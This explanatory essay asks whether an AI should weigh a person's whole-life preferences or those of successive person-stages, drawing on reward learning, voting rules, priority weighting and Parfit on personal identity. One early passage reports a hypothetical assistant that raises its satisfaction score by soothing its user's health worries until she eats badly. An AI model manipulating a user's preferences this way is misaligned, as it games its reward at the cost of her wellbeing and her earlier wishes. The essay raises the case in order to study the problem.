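# Persons or person-stages: whose preferences an AI should count

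## Persons, person-stages and preferences that change

Developers train many AI systems to act on what people want. People's preferences change, sometimes within an hour and sometimes over decades, so a system that serves one person for long enough will have to deal with these changes. Before anyone built such systems, philosophers were already debating whether a person's good depends on what the whole person wants across a life, on what each successive self wants, or on some mixture of these. AI designers face a practical version of this question when they decide which preferences a system should count and how much weight to give each.

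*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example that raises most of the problems with changing preferences. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. This section refers to the two dates as January and May.

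Alice made both requests, so in the plainest sense both are hers. A waiter would follow the latest instruction, but that rule is harder to apply here because in January Alice foresaw the May request and gave an instruction about it. If January Alice and May Alice were two flatmates, nobody would let one decide what the other eats. If they are simply one woman, she has given conflicting instructions and the assistant has to work out what she wants overall. Much of the disagreement about changing preferences is about how closely January Alice and May Alice resemble two separate people.

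She differs from them in one way that matters particularly for AI, because the assistant can affect which Alice there is. Carroll and colleagues continue the story with an assistant whose developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables, so it does that. Alice ends up eating badly, free of guilt and truly satisfied. The later Alice endorses what the assistant did, though it would have horrified the earlier Alice.

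Her switch could have several causes even without an AI's help. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) survey decades of psychology and economics on how wants shift, and they sort preferences into four layers: immediate urges, practical goals, commitments central to a person's identity, and abstract values. An urge can change while the other layers stay the same. People often plan to wait for the better option while both options are far off, then change their minds as the choice gets close, and hunger alone alters how impatient they are. Other changes come more slowly, with age. Adolescents care more about novelty and their peers' approval, while older adults care more about emotionally meaningful relationships. May Alice's two requests alone would not show whether she was just hungry, with her deeper preferences unchanged, or had concluded over four months that she would rather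 enjoy her food than live a little longer.

### Parts of a life

A person is the subject of a whole life, such as Alice from childhood to old age. A person-stage, or stage for short, is a part of that life, of any length, that we treat as a subject with its own preferences. "January Alice" is the stage that covers January, and Alice in her thirties is a longer stage. A time-slice is a stage with no duration or almost none. When two stages differ noticeably in character or values, we ordinarily call them the "earlier self" and the "later self".

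The idea that a life has parts fits most easily with a four-dimensional view of objects, which holds that things extend through time much as they extend through space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Parts* (2004) gives the example of standing on a cold floor with your head near a heater. You can be both cold and warm because your feet are cold and your head is warm. On the four-dimensional view, you-yesterday and you-tomorrow are parts of you in much the same way. Alice can both reject and want fast food because one part of her rejects it and another part wants it. Other philosophers hold that the whole of Alice is present at every moment of her life. For them, "January Alice" is a stilted way of saying what Alice was like in January.

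Four-dimensionalists disagree about what the name "Alice" refers to. Kaiserman's *Stage Theory and the Personite Problem*, which uses "person-stage" only for instantaneous parts, sets out the two main positions. Worm theorists hold that a person is the whole series of momentary parts that stand in the right relation to one another, one candidate being psychological continuity. Stage theorists hold that a person is one of those momentary parts, and that "Alice will regret this" is true because a later part, suitably related to her, regrets it. *Worms, Stages, and Sometimes Neither* (2025) proposes that the referent depends on context and may be a stage, a longer segment or the entire life. That fits ordinary speech fairly well, since "Alice is hungry" seems to concern a short part of her life and "Alice had a good life" the whole of it.

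An AI designer does not have to settle whether people have temporal parts before deciding how to weigh their preferences. Someone who thinks Alice is wholly present at every moment can still date her preferences and ask how much the January ones should count in May. Proving that people have temporal parts would not settle which parts matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* separates these two questions and lists four units that ethics might take as basic: the living human organism, the person, the shorter-lived self whose memories and aims remain closely linked, and the momentary experiencer. Choosing among them requires an ethical argument as well as a metaphysical one.

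### What there is to count

Suppose the unit is settled. There is still a choice about what to count on its behalf, because the word "satisfaction" covers at least three things:

- Satisfaction felt at a time. Alice enjoys the burger while she eats it.
- A preference held at a time about that same time. On a May evening she wants a burger that evening.
- A preference held at a time about other times, or about a whole life. In January she wants her May meals to be healthy, or wants not to spend her fifties in hospital.

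A system that measures one of these can serve the others badly. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) gives the example of Freud, who refused pain-killing drugs near the end of his life because he preferred thinking clearly in torment to being confusedly euphoric. An assistant that tracked how pleasant Freud's experience was would have urged him to take the drugs, even though his preference at that moment, about that moment, was to refuse them.

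Preferences about the present can also conflict with preferences about a life. Parfit imagines that someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, and you will always have one to hand. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, though the desire becomes painful if you leave it unsatisfied for an hour. You would rather not become an addict, and afterwards you will always regret having become one. Suppose we add up your desires by strength, with illustrative scores of +10 for each morning's satisfied craving and −3 for each day your standing wish not to be an addict goes unmet. Each day nets +7 and a year nets 2,555, which implies that the injection makes your life much better. Parfit finds that implausible, and it is hard to disagree. In *Well-Being and Time*, David Velleman similarly distinguishes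 how someone is doing at a moment from how well a longer period goes for them, and denies that adding up the moments gives the value of the life.

Parfit calls preferences "global" if they are about all of one's life, or a part of it considered as a whole, and "local" otherwise. He proposes counting only global preferences, because you had already considered the morning cravings when you formed your view of addiction. This works for the drug because he supposes that you would oppose addiction both before the injection and ever after. But Alice's global preferences may change. In January she may want a long and careful life, and in May a shorter one with better food. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a starker case in which a philosopher must choose between a post in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life he or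 she takes up. Counting only global preferences doesn't settle that choice unless we also specify whose global preferences to use.

Bykvist also distinguishes wants that are conditional on their own persistence from wants that are not. Many people want to be married only if they would still want it once married. But Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in future even if, by then, he has become dishonest and lazy. Alice's January request must be unconditional in this way, because telling the assistant to refuse her later requests would have been pointless if she had meant the instruction to lapse as soon as she changed her mind. This clarifies what she wanted in January, but doesn't settle whether the request binds her in May.

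### How an AI comes to have a view of what Alice wants

Nobody can write out in advance everything Alice wants, so developers have the AI infer it from her choices, ratings or words and then act on it. This is called value learning. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) lists the usual kinds of evidence, including demonstrations of a task, choices between two behaviours, and numerical ratings. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a standard method for chatbots in which people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one, which they find much easier than writing an ideal answer. A choice Alice makes in January is evidence of what she wants in January, and we can treat it as evidence of what she wants in May only if we assume she has not changed.

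The picks then serve to build a reward function, a rule that scores what the AI does. Given a request and a possible response, it returns a number, and a higher number stands for a response the person would like better. Usually the rule is itself a trained model that predicts picks nobody has made, since, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes, human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent. Liu and colleagues give the formula that commonly connects scores with picks, where r(A) is the score of response A:

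P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If a salad scores 2 and a takeaway scores 1, the formula predicts that Alice picks the salad about 73 per cent of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts 50 per cent. Developers fit the scores to the picks and then adjust the AI so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every January score would fit Alice's January picks equally well. Picks like these therefore cannot show whether she was better satisfied in January than in May, which is a problem for any rule that gives extra weight to the worse-off stage.

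Each reward function represents Alice's preferences at one time. The January function would score refusing the fast-food order above placing it, and the May function would do the reverse. Developers still mostly use a single function. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) identifies two ways they do this. They either adopt a particular set of values as a fixed target or, in a personalised assistant, target the user's currently inferred preferences.

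Anyone who wants to use more than one function needs an aggregation rule, a formula that turns many preference scores into one ranking of options. Suppose the options for dinner are a salad, a home-cooked burger and a takeaway. From January to March Alice ranks them in that order. In April and May she puts the home-cooked burger first, the takeaway next and the salad last. If each month has one vote, a majority favours the salad over either rival, three months to two. The Borda count, an old voting rule, gives an option one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it, and it produces another winner:

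| Option | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Home-cooked burger | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Takeaway | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The two rules choose different dinners from the same monthly preferences. A developer who never thinks about voting still uses a rule of this kind. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) proves that, with unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough reward function, the standard method ranks responses exactly by their Borda scores. So if someone pooled five months of Alice's choices evenly and fitted one function to them, the home-cooked burger would rank first in that ideal limit. Real data are sparser, so the match is looser. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise objects that pooling many people's judgments produces an AI that optimises an implicit aggregation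 rule, and it mentions alternatives that make the rule explicit. Both works are about groups of people, but the same arithmetic applies when each voter is Alice in a different month.

### Five answers

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes the designer's options as the latest preferences, earlier ones, or some more sophisticated combination. Once philosophers' proposals are included, five answers cover most of the ground:

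- The whole person: the AI follows the preferences Alice has about her life taken as a whole, and gives no separate vote to January or to May.
- Equal stages: the AI counts what every stage of Alice wants, and a stage's date makes no difference to its weight.
- Stages weighted by their relation to the present self: every stage counts, but a stage counts for less the weaker its psychological links with Alice as she is now.
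- The present self only: the AI does what Alice wants at the time, including whatever she then wants for her own past and future.
- The idealised self: the AI does what Alice would want if she knew more and reasoned better, even if no actual stage of her wants it.

The present-self answer is ambiguous because Alice's present preferences could be those she had when the assistant's reward function was set or those she has now. An assistant whose developers fixed its reward function in January keeps serving her January preferences until they change it, while one that updates daily serves her current ones. Carroll and colleagues treat these as separate proposals and add a third, which judges everything by the preferences Alice ends up with. They give an intuition for each. The current self has to live through the moment, the final self has hindsight, and the initial self seems safe from tampering,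 since an AI that answers only to Alice's January preferences appears to gain nothing by changing her later ones. They also find serious faults in all three proposals.

Idealisation, which asks what a person would want with full information, would reconcile the two Alices if they disagreed only about facts, for instance if May Alice had forgotten what her doctor told her. Bykvist doubts that it works in general, because what a person would want when fully informed still depends on their character, which can also change. January Alice and May Alice could both know everything about diet and life expectancy and still disagree about what to eat, and someone would then have to decide which of them to idealise.

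## When the choice between persons and stages changes the total

Suppose an AI adds up how satisfied people are at each stage of their lives and picks whatever gives the largest sum. Its designer can then skip the choice between counting persons and counting stages, because both give the same number. Say Alice scores 9 in her thirties and 1 in her forties, while her neighbour Ben scores 4 and 6. Adding person by person gives (9 + 1) + (4 + 6) = 20, and adding the four decades straight off also gives 20. In general, where w is the satisfaction of one stage:

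Sum over persons of (sum of w over that person's stages) = sum of w over everyone's stages

Grouping stages by person before adding them up usually doesn't change the total. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, a book on how governments should value policies that prevent deaths, points out an exception when lives can differ in length. Some versions of the stage sum subtract a "critical level" from every stage, so an extra stage raises the score only if its satisfaction exceeds that level. With a critical level of 2, an extra decade for Alice at satisfaction 1 raises her lifetime total by 1 and lowers the stage score by 1. An AI advising her on a treatment that would give her that decade would recommend it if it used the lifetime total and advise against it if it used the stage score.

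Under several other common rules, the two units come apart even when everyone lives equally long.

### Priority weighting

Priority weighting counts a gain for more when it goes to someone worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the standard formula, in which w₁ to w_N are the lifetime scores of N people:

Score = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N)

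Here g is a curve that always rises but gets flatter as it goes, so a point gained low down adds more than a point gained high up. The square root is one such curve. A designer who prefers stages can use the same formula and feed in the score of each stage instead of each lifetime. Compare two lives Alice might have, each lasting two decades:

| Alice's life | Lifetime total | Square root of the total | Sum of the two decades' square roots |
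|---|---|---|---|
| 9, then 1 | 10 | 3.16 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| 5, then 5 | 10 | 3.16 | 2.24 + 2.24 = 4.47 |

The whole-person version ranks the two lives equally, while the stage version ranks the even life higher. If Alice is the only user and the AI knows what each option will bring, whole-person weighting never changes a decision, because a bigger total always has a bigger square root.

Stage weighting does change decisions, and sometimes it leaves Alice with less satisfaction over her lifetime. A steady 4.5 in both decades scores 4.24, which is higher than the uneven life's 4, although her total has fallen from 10 to 9. The scores tie only when the even life drops to 4 in each decade, so a designer following this rule would give up as much as a fifth of her lifetime satisfaction to smooth it out. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, objects to priority for moments on these grounds. He imagines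 Joe, who can give himself a small benefit when he is badly off or a larger one when he is better off. The rule may favour the small one, so that, considering only Joe's welfare, "it might be better to do what is worse for him".

Chappell also shows that the whole-person version has a similar problem under uncertainty. Suppose Alice's lifetime score will be 9 if a coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, and the AI can add either 3 on heads or 2 on tails. The heads bonus gives the higher expected total, but its expected square root is 2.23, compared with 2.37 for the tails bonus, so the AI picks the smaller bonus.

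An AI that learns its scores from people's choices faces a further difficulty, because adding 100 to every score fits the choices equally well. The uneven life then becomes (109, 101) and the steady 4.5 becomes (104.5, 104.5). Their square roots sum to 20.49 and 20.45, so the uneven life now ranks higher. Anyone who applies priority weighting to stages therefore needs evidence other than choices to set the zero point.

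### Votes, vetoes and averages

Suppose three people share a household assistant and disagree about whether to pave the garden. Ruth is 70 and wants to keep it. Sam and Tess are both 30 and want it paved. Paving wins two to one if each person gets one vote. But if each person gets one vote per decade lived, Ruth's seven votes beat Sam and Tess's combined six. This count is simplified, since it includes early childhood, when people have no views on paving.

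Counting persons and counting stages can give different results even when everyone is the same age. Suppose three people are aged 50, and two of them favoured paving in three of their five decades, while the third always wanted the garden. If each person gets one vote, cast for the option he or she favoured in most decades, paving wins two to one. If the assistant instead counts each of the fifteen decades as a vote, the garden wins nine to six. Electoral districts can produce the same effect.

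Vetoes are even more sensitive to whether we count persons or stages. In the example of Alice's three dinners, suppose January Alice vetoes the takeaway and May Alice vetoes the salad. If every stage has a veto, only the home-cooked burger is left, which seems a sensible compromise. But if Ben joins them and vetoes the burger, there is nothing to eat. If instead each person has one veto and May Alice casts Alice's, only the takeaway is left. Dividing Alice's year into weeks could add vetoes but never remove one, so the outcome of stage vetoes depends heavily on how many stages she has. That number is hard to settle when stages can overlap.

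Dividing each person's total satisfaction by the length of their life can change whom the AI should favour. Suppose Alice lives for 80 years and Ben for 40, and an AI can raise either Alice's satisfaction by 1 point in every year of her life or Ben's by 1.5 points in every year of his. Alice would gain 80 points and Ben 60, so a sum favours Alice. Dividing each gain by that person's lifespan gives 1 for Alice and 1.5 for Ben, which favours Ben. Averaging over all 120 years of both lives instead gives 0.67 for Alice and 0.5 for Ben, which favours Alice again.

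Averaging also gives an odd result within a single life. In *The (im)possibility of prudence*, Moreno (2025) treats a life as a population of person-stages and notes that sums and averages rank equally long lives the same way, so they can disagree only when lives differ in length. One of Moreno's requirements is that a life should not become worse when its existing stages improve and it gains further stages worth having. Changing a life of (8, 8) to (9, 9, 1) does both, but it lowers the average from 8 to 6.3 while raising the total from 16 to 19. Adding meets this requirement but must violate another, because Moreno shows that six plausible requirements on comparing lives, including this one, cannot all hold together.

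### Preferences about other times

So far each number has measured how satisfied a stage was with its own time. People also want things for other times and for their lives as a whole. When those preferences are included, even the plain sum can depend on whether we count persons or stages.

Suppose that from her thirties to her seventies, Alice wants her novel published, with a strength of 2. In her eighties she wants it burned, with a strength of 6. An AI that counts her preference in each decade separately gets 5 × 2 = 10 for publishing and 6 for burning, so it favors publishing. An AI that counts one preference for her whole life, and takes the latest, burns the novel. The totals differ even though neither method takes square roots, because a wish held for fifty years counts as five wishes on the first method and at most one on the second.

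It is also unclear which stage benefits. If the assistant refuses the fast-food order in May, it does what January Alice wanted, but it seems strange that her January went better because of something that happened in May. Adler quotes Ben Bradley's example of Kate, a pianist who practises hard through September and then plays superbly. If the concert made her better off during the practice, it would be hard to see the practice as a sacrifice. It is also hard to assign the benefit to May, since by then Alice wants something else. The choice of stage doesn't affect a simple sum, provided the benefit is counted once, but it can change the total under a rule that gives more weight to worse-off stages.

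Adler argues more generally that some goods exist only across time. Suppose what matters to Ahmed is adopting a goal, working on it and then achieving it, and he could do this with either of two goals, G or H. Completing either sequence is worth 10. A mixed sequence, such as adopting G, working on G and then achieving H by luck, is worth nothing. Scores for the separate steps can't add up to these values. Swapping the achievements in the two complete sequences produces two mixed sequences with the same six steps, so any scores that give the complete pair 20 also give the mixed pair 20, when it should get 0. An AI that scores Ahmed's life step by step will miss this difference in value, however good its information about each step.

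### Complete lives or parts of lives

Moral philosophers have debated much the same choice of unit in discussing fairness between people. The usual view is that fairness concerns complete lives. Thomas Nagel held that an egalitarian principle applies to the prospective quality of people's lives "as a whole, from birth to death". Bidadanure gives some of the reasons in *Justice Across Ages: A Response to Critics* (2023). One person may have less than another today because of earlier choices, or because of an investment that will benefit them later, and someone who suffers bad luck now can receive compensation in future.

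Dennis McKerlie challenged this view in 1989 because it permits great inequality at every moment as long as people take turns. *Equality, Priority, and Time* (Kappel 1997) quotes Larry Temkin's version, which has two men called Job1 and Job2. Job1 is healthy, rich and loved, while Job2 is a sick and bereaved beggar who sleeps in the street. After forty years they swap, and over their whole lives they do equally well. Most people feel there is something to complain about here, but an egalitarian who counts only complete lives has no complaint.

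Galanis and Veneziani (2017), in *Equality of when?*, put cases like this into numbers. Each life has four periods, and everyone is born at the same time:

| Case | Half the people | The other half | Comparing complete lives | Comparing period by period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | Equal | Equal |
| Swap | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 10, 10 | Equal | Unequal |
| Permanent | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Unequal | As unequal as the swap, on most measures |

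The last column is a problem for McKerlie's alternative, since it seems much worse never to get a turn. When people are born at different times, one could compare people alive at the same moment, or compare one person's old age with another's. Galanis and Veneziani favour the second as a target for society because it gives everyone the same pattern of life. That target allows the old to live in misery while the young thrive, as long as every generation is treated the same way. They reply that this is a bad way to arrange a life but treats nobody unequally.

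Huemer's *Non-Egalitarianism* uses a similar set of cases against equality itself. One premise is that it makes no difference how evenly satisfaction is spread across one person's life, so the swap is as good as the even case. In each period of both the swap and the permanent case, half the people have 10 and half have 0. If a period's value depends only on what happens in it, and the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its periods, then the permanent case is as good as the swap, and so as good as the even case. Those who judge equality over complete lives can reject the step from the swap to the permanent case, because whether a 0 is unfair to someone depends on what else that person gets.

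Kappel concludes instead that examples like the two Jobs support giving priority to the badly off rather than equality. In *Dimensions of Equality* (2001), McKerlie agrees at least that priority is easier to defend than equality when applied to particular times or within one life. In one of the cases Adler reports from McKerlie, a person thinks it more important to relieve intense pain than to reduce milder pain by a larger amount at some other time.

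The opposing intuition is that a gain elsewhere in the same life can compensate a person for a loss, but a gain to someone else cannot. Nagel's best-known example of priority is a parent choosing between a city, where a sick child can get treatment, and a suburb, which would be better for a healthy one. Parfit's figures, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them, are 20 for the healthy child and 10 for the sick child in the city, against 25 and 9 in the suburb. Many people feel some pull towards the city, even though its total is 30 and the suburb's is 34. If the same figures described two halves of one child's life, it is hard to see why a parent should choose the smaller total. Priority for stages has to treat the two choices alike. Adler regards this as a serious fault, at least for beings who can think of their past and future as their own. A cow that is hungry today gets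 no consolation from having eaten well last year, so moments may be the right unit for cows.

Adler answers the pain case by denying that well-being rises in proportion to whatever we are measuring. If relief from intense pain does more for someone's life than an equal reduction in mild pain, a plain lifetime total already favors relieving the intense pain. In his example, two people have equal lifetime scores of 30, and each period's score is the square root of one good plus the square root of another. In one period, Kim has 9 units of the first good and Leia has 25. Ten more units for Kim in that period would raise her lifetime score to 31.36, while fifteen more for Leia would raise hers only to 31.32, so the smaller gift adds more well-being.

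This reply works for pain ratings, money or hours of sleep, but not for numbers that already measure well-being. An AI's designer will often not know which kind of number a user's ratings are, and so may not know whether a flattening curve corrects the scale or gives priority to bad times. The pain case is therefore weaker evidence for counting stages than it first appears.

The two views can also be combined. McKerlie (1997), in *Priority and Time*, suggests first calculating the value of each life, with extra weight for benefits at bad times, and then giving priority to the people whose lives contain the least value. Parfit's view of personal identity is relevant to the dispute because it may imply that fairness also applies to parts of a life but matters less.

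### Fairness to several users over time

AI researchers face the same choice when one system serves a group. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, propose judging such a system by all its decisions over time, since a series of decisions can satisfy people whom no single decision could. Their example is an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten restaurants, it counts how often each friend has had the kind of food they prefer so far. It then multiplies the counts from all the checks, a rule called Nash welfare, as though each friend at each check were a separate individual.

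A smaller case shows what this does. Ana likes Thai food, Ben likes Italian, and they have twenty dinners.

| Schedule | Counts after 10 dinners | Counts after 20 | Product at the end only | Product over both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Thai, then ten Italian | Ana 10, Ben 0 | Ana 10, Ben 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Alternating | Ana 5, Ben 5 | Ana 10, Ben 10 | 100 | 2,500 |

The first schedule follows the same pattern as the two Jobs. Scoring only the final counts doesn't penalize it, but scoring both checks rules it out. Checking after every dinner would be too strict, because either Ana or Ben has a count of zero after the first meal, so every schedule scores zero. Klassen and colleagues warn that a high score may be difficult or impossible with checks this frequent. The number of "individuals" therefore depends on how often the designer checks, not on whether Ana's tastes or character have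 changed. These "individuals" also aren't quite the stages philosophers argue about, since Ana's second count still includes her first ten dinners.

When all the counts are positive, multiplying them ranks schedules the same way as adding their logarithms, so multiplying is priority weighting with a different curve. Klassen and colleagues mention that a designer could instead combine each person's versions first and then combine across people, or the reverse. If both steps multiply, the order makes no difference, because a product is the same however its factors are grouped. The order matters when the steps use different rules, for instance adding up each friend's satisfaction over time and then multiplying across friends, which treats each friend as one person.

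In their position paper, they leave open which scheme suits people best, but they note that a system aiming for a high score will generally have to remember some of the past. How much it must remember depends on the unit. If the assistant adds up priority-weighted scores for separate evenings, and tonight's booking affects only tonight, it can choose without knowing who lost out last month. If it gives priority by lifetime totals, it needs a record of how Ana and Ben have done so far and some forecast of how they will do later.

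## Parfit's view of personal identity and the case for counting parts of a life

The idea that fairness concerns complete lives assumes that a life is unified enough for a benefit at sixty to make up for a loss at twenty. Derek Parfit questioned this, arguing that Alice at twenty is less closely connected to herself at sixty than most people suppose, and less closely than she is to herself next week. If he is right, an AI that serves her for forty years may be wrong to treat her as a single client throughout.

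### The Simple View and the Complex View

In the 1973 paper *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit contrasts two views of what makes someone the same person over time. On the Simple View, being the same person is a further fact, beyond any facts about bodies and minds. It holds completely or not at all, so any future experience will be either wholly Alice's or not hers. On the Complex View, being the same person consists only in physical and psychological links, such as a continuing body, memories and lasting traits, and these links come in degrees. Parfit later called the Complex View reductionism.

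Parfit compares people with nations. The Norman Conquest weakened the links between England before 1066 and England afterwards. Someone who knew exactly which links had survived could still ask whether it was the same nation, but would have nothing left to find out. We can speak of one England throughout, or divide its history into Anglo-Saxon, medieval and post-imperial England. On the Complex View, we can describe a life in either way too, and "Alice's earlier self" names a part of her life to which she now has only weak links. Parfit warns that talking this way doesn't mean we have discovered a new type of thing.

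Parfit compares personal identity to kinship. A mother and a remote cousin are both relatives, but nobody concludes that they are equally close. In the same way, the connection between January Alice and May Alice can have degrees, even though they either are or aren't the same person.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, supports reductionism with a range of imaginary operations. In the first, surgeons do nothing to you. In the next, they replace a few of your cells with cells like Greta Garbo's, and you wake with a few apparent memories of her life and a new liking for acting. Each operation replaces more cells, until the last destroys your body and builds a copy of Garbo at thirty. Clearly, you survive the first operation but not the last. If survival is all or nothing, then somewhere in the middle a handful of cells determines whether you survive, and no experiment could show where.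 Reductionists can say instead that in the middle cases "Will it be me?" is an empty question, like asking whether a few grains of sand make a heap, because once you know which physical and psychological connections will hold, you know everything that will happen.

Parfit admits that this is hard to believe. If the patient will wake in agony, you want to know whether you will feel it, and "partly" doesn't sound like an answer. He also accepts that if something like a soul carried our memories and character, patients might stay entirely themselves up to some point and then change completely. But the evidence suggests that the brain carries them, and that the links can weaken by any amount.

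### Connectedness, continuity and Relation R

Connectedness consists of direct psychological links, such as when Alice remembers an experience, carries out an intention she formed earlier, or still has a trait she had before. There can be many such links or few, so connectedness has degrees. Suikkanen explains in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories* that Parfit counts two stages as strongly connected if they have at least half as many links as hold from one day to the next in nearly every actual life.

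Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. At eighty, Alice may remember nothing of being thirty, but she is strongly connected to herself at seventy-nine, who was strongly connected to herself at seventy-eight, and so on back. If she starts with a full set of links to her thirty-year-old self and loses 5 per cent of those remaining each year, she has 60 per cent at forty, 36 per cent at fifty and 8 per cent at eighty. She stops being strongly connected to her thirty-year-old self after fourteen years, but continuity holds throughout because each year she keeps 95 per cent of her links with the year before. Real lives are less regular. Parfit notes that an old man can be closer to himself in childhood than to himself in youth, so the number of years between two stages is not enough to work out how connected they are.

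Parfit uses "Relation R" to mean connectedness, continuity, or both, with any cause, so the links would count even if a machine had copied them into a new brain. Continuity, as he defines it, either holds or doesn't, and it is transitive. If Alice at eighty is continuous with Alice at fifty, and Alice at fifty with Alice at twenty, then Alice at eighty is continuous with Alice at twenty. Connectedness need not be transitive. In the 1973 paper, Parfit adds that continuity has degrees "in its nature", because the connections that make it up have degrees.

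### The division case

Parfit's best-known argument concerns an operation that the philosopher David Wiggins imagined. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, works up to it in steps:

1. Surgeons move your whole brain into a body that has none. The person who wakes has your character and seems to remember your life. Most people would agree, after some thought, that this person is you.
2. People have survived the destruction of half their brain. So it seems that you would also survive if surgeons moved one half of your brain and destroyed the other.
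3. Surgeons move both halves, each into its own body. Two people wake, and both have your character and apparent memories.

It is hard to see how you could be neither of them, since in the second operation one half was enough for you to survive, and the only difference now is that the other half has survived as well. "How could a double success be a failure?" Parfit asks. It is also hard to see what could make you one and not the other, since they start out exactly alike. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) gives an argument against your being both. If you were the same person as each of them, they would be the same person as each other, but they are two people.

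After Wiggins's operation, the two resulting people could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met, so it is hard to insist that they are one person with two bodies and a divided mind. Parfit doesn't think divided minds are absurd. He imagines disconnecting the halves of his brain during a maths exam, trying a different method with each, and reuniting them to write up the better answer. But in the exam he has only one body, and his mind soon reunites.

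Parfit concludes that we should stop asking which of the two resulting people is you, because your relation to each contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. Regarding the operation as death would be like regarding a drug that doubled your remaining years as death, except that the extra years after the operation run at the same time. Parfit (1993) later restated the argument: since identity can relate one person to only one person, while what matters in survival could relate one person to two, identity cannot be what matters.

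David Lewis tried to preserve the importance of identity by saying that two persons were present all along and shared their stages until the operation. Parfit replies that, even on this account, what matters can hold without identity. The shared stage before the operation is related, in the way that matters, to later stages of both persons, but neither person includes the other's later stages.

The division case alone gives little support for counting stages. Both of the people who wake are as closely linked to you as you will be to yourself tomorrow, so the case doesn't show what happens when links weaken. To explore that, Parfit imagines two people fusing. Someone who hates red hair and always votes Labour merges with someone who loves red hair and always votes Conservative, and the result is a floating voter who doesn't care about hair. This is neither clearly survival nor clearly death,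 which suggests that what matters in survival has degrees. Parfit then proposes that connectedness matters more than continuity, but says that defending this claim for people like us would take more arguments than he has space to give, and the case for stages depends heavily on those arguments.

### From less identity to less importance

The moral argument in the 1973 paper has five premises:

1. Being the same person consists only in physical and psychological relations.
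2. So identity involves less than believers in the Simple View suppose. In Parfit's phrase it is "less deep", and this is true even of Alice today and Alice tomorrow.
3. Between some parts of a life, usually distant ones, the relations also hold to a reduced degree.
4. If a morally important fact turns out to be less deep, we can plausibly claim that it is less important.
5. If a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, we can plausibly claim that it has less importance there, and in extreme cases none.

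Parfit supports the last premise by appealing to family duties. Most people think they owe less to remote relatives than to close ones, and perhaps nothing to very remote ones. By the same reasoning, a convict with only weak links to his younger self, who committed the crime, might deserve less punishment, as a minor accomplice would. Commitments might also weaken. Parfit's main example is a Russian nobleman who expects to lose his ideals. Parfit claims only that such conclusions, none of which strictly follows, are more plausible on the Complex View than on the Simple View.

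### Wider scope or less weight

When Parfit turns to fairness, the two moral premises lead in different directions. Suppose a child can undergo a hardship that costs 4 and produces a benefit of 6. The benefit will go either to the same child as an adult or to somebody else. Most people think the hardship is easier to justify if the child gets the benefit. On the Complex View the links between child and adult may be weak, so we may want to treat the two cases alike. But we can do that by applying fairness to both or to neither:

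| View | Child gets the benefit as an adult | Someone else gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual view | Acceptable | Unfair |
| Fairness has wider scope | Unfair, or harder to justify | Unfair |
| Fairness has no weight | Acceptable | Acceptable |

If fairness applies between the stages of a life as well as between people, the stage becomes the unit that matters for fairness. A child can then have a complaint against a gain to the adult they will become, much as one person can have a complaint against another's gain. An AI built on this idea would need to know roughly where one stage ends and the next begins, and might then apply priority weighting to stages.

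If it matters less that the same person gets the benefit, it also matters less which person or stage gets it, so fairness has less weight. If fairness has no weight, neither persons nor stages are needed as units. There is, as Parfit puts it, "a gain, a loss, another gain", and only their sizes count. An AI built on this idea would simply add up the gains and losses.

Parfit thinks the loss of weight is the stronger effect, so on balance the Complex View supports utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total of benefits minus burdens. He asks us to imagine that we can relieve suffering in only one of two nations, and could do more for the one that had an easier time in earlier centuries. Most of us wouldn't let mankind suffer more to even out the nations' histories. If lives are like those histories, we shouldn't accept more suffering to even out lives either. He allows that we might demand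 fair shares for successive selves, but says, without giving reasons, that the demand would be rare.

The comparison with nations doesn't clearly favour a plain sum over fairness between stages. One reason we care less about fairness between nations is that the people in them can have claims. If the stages of a life correspond to the citizens of a nation, we should care about fairness between stages. Parfit focuses on experiences, which can be good or bad but can't be treated unfairly. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, rejects Parfit's moral conclusions but suggests a better argument for focusing on experiences rather than stages. Stages overlap, have fuzzy edges, and are just a convenient way to talk about psychological links. It would be odd to give their boundaries the importance we used to give the boundaries between people.

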